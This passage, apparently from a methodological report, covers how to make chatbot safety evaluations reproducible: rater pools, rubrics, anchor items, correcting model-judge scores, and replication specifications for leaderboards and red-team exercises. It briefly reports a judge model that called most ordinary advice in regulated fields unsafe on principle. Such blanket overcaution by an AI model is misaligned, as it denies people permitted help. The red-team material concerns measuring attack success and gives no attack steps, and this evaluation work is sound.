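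In the first plan, the laboratory must assign conversations to raters at random, or a strict rater might receive all the medical questions. If it is comparing two chatbots, it should use about half as many prompts and give both answers to each prompt to the same rater, in random order and without the chatbots' names.

In the second plan, the laboratory may prefer to pick conversations that look contentious, since it would learn little from 40 people agreeing that a recipe is harmless. If it does, the average over those 100 conversations will not estimate the chatbot's overall unsafe rate, and the laboratory should not publish it as that rate.

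## Which other design choices make results reproducible?

Having the same raters judge every system is one of the best-tested choices, and it roughly doubled the stability of one set of translation rankings. The evidence for most other choices is indirect. In the table, "tested" means that researchers compared results with and without the choice, though not always in safety work. "Inferred" means that statistics or related studies support the choice, and "sensible" means that only reasoning supports it.

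| Choice | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the level at which it should hold | Sensible | A narrower claim |
| Ask about observable behaviour | Inferred | Time to write the questions, and harms that nobody listed |
| Match the rating format to the claim | Sensible | Extra questions if the laboratory needs both a score and a ranking |
| Give one rater every chatbot's answer to a prompt | Tested on translations | Raters may start to recognise the chatbots |
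| Describe the raters and their recruitment | Inferred | Some loss of privacy |
| Include hidden repeats | Inferred | Extra ratings |
| Carry anchor items from round to round | Tested on model judges, inferred for people | A tenth of the ratings or more |
| Store the answers and the exact chatbot version | Inferred | Safe storage of harmful text |
| Fix exclusions and analysis in advance | Inferred | Less freedom to react to surprises |
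| Correct a model judge with human labels | Tested in simulations and on Chatbot Arena data | Hundreds of human labels for each chatbot |
| Release individual ratings with rater codes | Sensible | Risk of identifying raters |

### The claim and the rubric

Harvey and colleagues borrow a four-stage account of measurement from the social sciences: define the concept, turn the definition into an instrument, apply it, and check whether the results are reliable and valid. At the first stage, a laboratory might replace "this chatbot is safe" with "adults recruited in Britain would call fewer than 5% of this version's answers about medicines unsafe". The more specific claim states the rater pool, the chatbot version, the kind of prompt and the limit, so another laboratory knows what to keep the same. It also makes clear that the score has to replicate, not only the ranking.

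The wording of a rubric affects how well raters agree. "Is this answer responsible?" leaves each rater to decide what responsibility requires, while "Does the answer state a dose?" can be checked against the text. Experts judging empathy agreed better on questions of the second kind, and a study of automated judges gives similar evidence. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated a chatbot's answers to sensitive questions into five languages and had six language models judge every version. Many of the questions asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge that applies a criterion consistently should reach the same verdict on a translation.

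For advice and automated decisions, Krippendorff's alpha between languages was 0.39 to 0.83 on whether the answer contained warnings and 0.63 to 0.97 on whether it contained an explanation. Alpha was only 0.09 to 0.58 on whether the answer was "safe", among the five judges whose alpha could be calculated. The advantage of specific questions was much less clear for answers about violence and crime. These results support writing human rubrics in the same way only indirectly, because people may find different questions easy.

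A list of specific behaviours will miss any danger that its writers did not foresee. The laboratory can add one open question, such as "Is anything else in this answer dangerous?", and report the replies separately, because they will probably replicate less well than the ratings of the listed behaviours.

### Scores, comparisons and response options

A legal limit requires a score for each chatbot, so raters have to judge answers one at a time. To support a claim about which chatbot is safer, raters only need to compare answers. The ReproHum repeats do not show that either format is more repeatable in general, so the choice between them should depend on the claim being tested. Comparing every pair takes much more work as chatbots are added, since ten chatbots make 45 pairs.

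A laboratory that needs both absolute and comparative safety ratings can show raters two answers together, ask whether each is safe, and then ask which is safer. But a mildly risky answer may look harmless beside instructions for making a weapon, so a second laboratory would have to show the same pairs to replicate the ratings.

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers and lists sensitivity to the rating scale among the recurring problems of human evaluation. There is no good evidence that any one number of options is best for safety work. A reasonable default is to offer "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure", and to ask about severity only after an "unsafe" rating. The laboratory needs to decide beforehand how to count "unsure", because that choice can change the score, as it did in NIST's pilot.

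### Choosing raters and sharing out the work

Different rater pools can give the same chatbot different scores, so a second laboratory needs to know who the first laboratory's raters were and how it recruited them. A useful description covers the platform, country, language, entry requirements, training, pay and dates. It also includes how many people started and how many the laboratory removed.

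Riley and colleagues tested whether raters should do equal shares of the work. Rankings were more stable with equal shares for English-to-German translation, but with very unequal shares for English-to-Chinese. They attribute the second result to raters who disagreed about single documents but agreed over many, which meant that one person rating a whole batch gave a steadier ranking than several people each rating a small part. They still recommend equal shares, along with training to reduce such disagreement. The case for equal shares is stronger for safety scores, because one rater who does a very large share of the ratings can cancel the benefit of a large panel.

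Riley and colleagues also tried correcting for strictness afterwards, by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores and dividing by their spread. This made rankings more stable, especially when the same raters had not judged every system. The corrected scores cannot be used to estimate an unsafe rate, because every rater's average becomes zero. A panel that found 2% of answers unsafe would have the same average as one that found 20%.

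### Hidden repeats and anchor items

A hidden repeat is an item that a rater sees a second time without warning. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, used 80 hidden repeats to check the consistency of two people who labelled examples as annoying or not, among other things. One person gave the same label both times for 61 of the 80 repeats, and the other did so for 67. The second person's rate of "annoying" labels on one group of papers also rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days.

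The repeats alone would not have revealed that rise, because only two of this person's repeated labels changed to "annoying" and none changed back. Eighty repeats are enough to measure a consistency of 80% to within about 9 percentage points, but too few to detect a modest change in strictness. Showing the items in random order gave more protection, because any drift then affected all groups of papers about equally and distorted comparisons between groups less than the rates themselves.

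Anchor items, a fixed set of saved conversations that the laboratory includes in every round, are better suited to detecting drift. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested the idea on a product monitored by a language model judge, which scores the product's answers. To tell whether the product had got worse or the judge had changed, Li had the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items with human labels, on the same principle as re-rating stored answers.

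The method detected a silent switch to another version of the judge in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

The same logic applies to people, although nobody seems to have tested it on safety raters. Suppose that 100 raters each judge 40 conversations per round, four of them anchors, and that ratings vary as in the earlier pilot. With new raters in the second round, the standard error of the change in the anchors' unsafe rate is:

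√(2 × (100/100 + 1,100/400)) = 2.7 percentage points

So by spending a tenth of the budget on anchors, the laboratory can detect a change in strictness of a little over 5 points. Ten anchors per rater would lower the smallest detectable change to about 4 points. Returning raters may remember the anchors, and an anchor set from 2026 may contain none of the dangers that matter in 2028. To limit both problems, the laboratory can replace a few anchors each round and keep the rest.

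The set of human-labeled items also has to stay unchanged. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends giving such a set a version number and a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file, so that any change to the file changes the code. In its example, a model's kappa with human labels falls from 0.61 to 0.58 after one update, which passes, and to 0.53 after another change, which triggers a warning. Such thresholds are useful only if the set has enough items, because kappa can drop by 0.08 by chance in a small set.

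### Saved answers, fixed plans and published ratings

When a chatbot's safety score falls, re-rating stored answers can show whether the chatbot got worse or the raters got stricter, but only if the laboratory has kept a full record. That record should include the conversation, the exact chatbot version, the date, the developer's hidden instructions, any filters or tools, and the settings that control randomness. Storage is cheap, but some of the text may be dangerous or private, so the laboratory may have to share it only with approved researchers.

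Laboratories need to set their rules for excluding raters before the ratings arrive. Suppose 100 raters do equal work and call 10% of answers unsafe on average, but ten of them never call anything unsafe. Removing those ten raises the score to 11.1%. They may be careless or sincerely tolerant, and a laboratory that decides after seeing the score can pick the explanation it prefers. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 questions about human evaluation that a team can mostly answer in advance, including how it chooses the answers, trains the raters and processes their responses. There is little direct proof from psychology that making plans public helps findings replicate, but public plans let readers check whether a team departed from them.

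If researchers publish individual ratings, other people can repeat the analysis and try a different one. Each rater needs a code that stays the same across items and rounds. Otherwise an analyst cannot tell whether ten strict people or a hundred slightly strict ones produced a high score, or whether returning raters changed their minds. The code should not be linked to the rater's account on the recruitment platform. A rare combination of age, ethnicity and occupation can still identify someone, so it is safer to publish these details in broad categories.

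### Can a language model replace the raters?

A model judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply and often gives the same verdict when it grades an answer again. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%. But Llama's scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, and Qwen's at only 0.340. On average, Llama scored the answers 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen 9.5 points.

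These were old models judging the quality of answers from an even older one, GPT-2. The nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is remarkably high for open-ended answers, and another team should check it. Even so, repeated runs of a model share the same training and instructions, so a misunderstanding recurs each time.

In the study with translated answers, GPT-4o mini gave every translated piece of advice the same safety verdict as the English original, and apparently gave all the answers one verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the same answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not advise people in regulated fields. A laboratory could reproduce its own result perfectly with either judge.

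In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared safety ratings from earlier GPT models with those of 112 people on the 350 conversations in DICES. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.61 with the share of people who called each conversation unsafe. When the researchers reduced its ratings to "safe" or "unsafe", GPT-4 matched the average opinion better than about four fifths of the individual raters did.

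GPT-4's errors followed a pattern, however. It rated as safe 27 conversations that most people called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given apparently harmless advice on medicine, law, money or relationships. In another 21 cases GPT-4 was stricter than most people, usually because the chatbot had made a biased remark or failed to condemn one. GPT-4 would therefore rate a chatbot that gave more advice as safer than the public would. Today's models are far better, but a high correlation can still hide this kind of error. A laboratory should therefore read the cases where its judge and its human raters disagree.

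Newer model judges can agree with people as well as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) checked two model judges on 80 examples. For final answers, the correlation was 0.820 between judges and people and 0.780 between people. Kappa between judges and people on the "unsafe" label was 0.741. But the sample was balanced, and unsafe answers are usually much rarer. If 2% of answers are unsafe, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will label 6.7% of all answers unsafe.

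Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct such a number with a sample that people have also labelled. This means solving the earlier formula for a judge's reported rate, with the same *s* (unsafe answers caught) and *f* (harmless answers wrongly flagged):

corrected unsafe rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge flags 10% of answers as unsafe and, measured against human labels, catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5.9%. If the human sample contains 100 unsafe and 100 harmless answers, the margin of error is about 4.7 percentage points, however many answers the judge grades. Almost all of that margin comes from uncertainty about the 5% figure, because most answers are harmless. Labelling 900 more harmless answers cuts it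 to about 1.5 points. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot and using the results to decide which kind of answer needs more labels.

The correction treats the human verdict as the truth, so it cannot help when people disagree. It also fails if the judge makes different errors on different chatbots, as automatic graders have done with Claude's indirect refusals and with answers produced under attack. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one human-labelled sample for several chatbots without a specific justification. Separate samples require more human labelling, but they let the correction account for the judge's errors on each chatbot.

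### What papers disclose now

Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers for 20 details that another team would want when repeating the study. The median paper reported seven, and no paper reported all 20. Some details do not apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16.

| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
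| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Where the raters came from (recruitment platform) | 35% |
| Who was allowed to take part | 14% |
| Any measure of statistical uncertainty | 10% |
| Filtering of the ratings | 6% |
| A calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

The median was three raters and 170 items among papers that reported these numbers. Only 26 of the 284 papers concerned safety, so the rates describe research on AI-written text in general. Some papers may not mention filtering because the researchers did none, but a reader can't tell which ones.

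Careful reporting can still contain mistakes. Mei and colleagues offer an example paragraph, based on their own study, that gives 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions and a kappa of 0.54. Elsewhere, their paper gives 81% and 0.51. Readers can resolve such a discrepancy only if they have the individual labels.

The most complete standard form is the Human Evaluation Datasheet. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents the current version, which grew out of the ReproHum repeats. It has questions on the number of raters, their expertise, pay, recruitment and training, and whether they knew the researchers. It also covers the exact wording of the task, the size of the scale, whether ratings were relative or absolute, the exclusions and the statistical tests. Agreement between raters and each rater's agreement with their own earlier answers have separate entries. Belz and Thomson want researchers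 to complete the form before the experiment and not change the design afterwards.

That would fill most of the gaps in the table above. But the form has no questions about the exact version of the system or about persistent rater codes, so a safety laboratory should add both. The form is also long, although Belz and Thomson say it gets much quicker to complete with practice. Mei and colleagues point out that researchers fill in such checklists themselves and reviewers rarely audit the answers.

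### A specification for a leaderboard

| | What the second laboratory needs |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | A few named pairs, such as "A is safer than B", for a stated kind of prompt and rater pool |
| **Answers** | Saved answers from dated versions, including several chatbots that stay in every round |
| **Prompts** | The full list and the rule for choosing it |
| **Raters** | The recruitment rules, training and pay, so that it can find new people from the same pool |
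| **Task** | The exact question, with both answers shown to one rater in random order and without names |
| **Analysis** | The exclusions, the treatment of ties and the computer code, all dated before the first vote |
| **Data** | Every vote, with codes for the rater, the prompt and the pair |

Before anyone pays for a repeat study, the first laboratory can check whether its ranking holds across smaller groups of its own raters. *STABLEVAL* (2026) defines a ranking's stability this way, using Kendall's tau. A low value suggests that the ranking may not replicate. Even if the value is high, a second laboratory is still needed, because all the groups come from the same pool of raters.

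Riley and colleagues set a strict standard for translation evaluations, requiring every significant difference to keep its direction when the evaluation is repeated. If a lead is only just significant, a repeat evaluation of the same size has about an 8% chance of reversing it. A leaderboard with ten such pairs would fail this standard more than half the time if the pairs were independent.

A fairer rule is to count a named pair as a failed replication only if its order reverses and the change is larger than the two margins of error combined:

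combined margin = √(first margin² + second margin²)

Suppose raters prefer A in 55% of votes in the first run and 48% in the second, each with a margin of 3 points. The 7-point drop exceeds the combined margin of 4.2 points, so the claim has failed. A drop from 53% to 49% would fall within that margin and leave the claim unresolved. The margins must allow for differences between raters and, if the second laboratory writes new prompts, between prompts. This rule is sensible but untested. By chance alone, it would fail no more than about one pair in 40, which is a reason to name only a few pairs.

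### A specification for a red-team exercise

| | What the second laboratory needs |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | An attack success rate for listed goals, by a stated kind of attacker in a stated time |
| **Chatbot** | Access to the same version, with the same hidden instructions, filters and settings |
| **Goals** | The full list, with written success criteria and examples just inside and just outside them |
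| **Attackers** | The rules on experience, pay, hours, tools and knowledge of earlier attacks |
| **Judging** | The instructions for judges who did not take part in the attacks, and a set of already judged transcripts as anchors |
| **Counting** | The number of attempts per goal, and whether repeated successes count |
| **Data** | Every transcript, including failed attempts, with codes for the attacker and the goal |

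Continued access to the tested chatbot is the hardest requirement to meet, because only the developer can keep an old version available. The developer would have to promise to do so before the first exercise begins.

The second laboratory should start by having new judges label the first laboratory's transcripts. If the success rate changes by more than the combined margin, the judging has failed to replicate, and new attacks are not yet worth paying for. If the judging holds, new attackers try the same goals. The rate fails to replicate if it differs from the original by more than the combined margin.

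The 95% margin of error must treat each attacker, with all their attempts, as one observation. Suppose 40 people each try all the goals and achieve 30% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. The margin is 1.96 × 20 / √40 = 6.2 points. The margin for the difference between two such exercises is 8.8 points, so a second result of 36% would be consistent with the first, but 42% would not.

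With ten attackers in each exercise, the combined margin grows to about 17.5 points, so even a rise from 30% to 45% would not count as a failure to replicate. Because a small exercise is unlikely to fail this test, passing it is only weak evidence that the result replicates. The two laboratories should agree beforehand on the largest difference they would accept, as with a developer's claim that an update did no harm.

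A report of a single failure needs a simpler rule. The first laboratory replays the attack and states how often it works. If the reported rate is at least 20%, a second laboratory that replays the same conversation 30 times on the same version of the chatbot should almost always see the attack work at least once. If the report were accurate, all 30 replays would fail at most about once in 800 tries, so that result would count as a failed replication.
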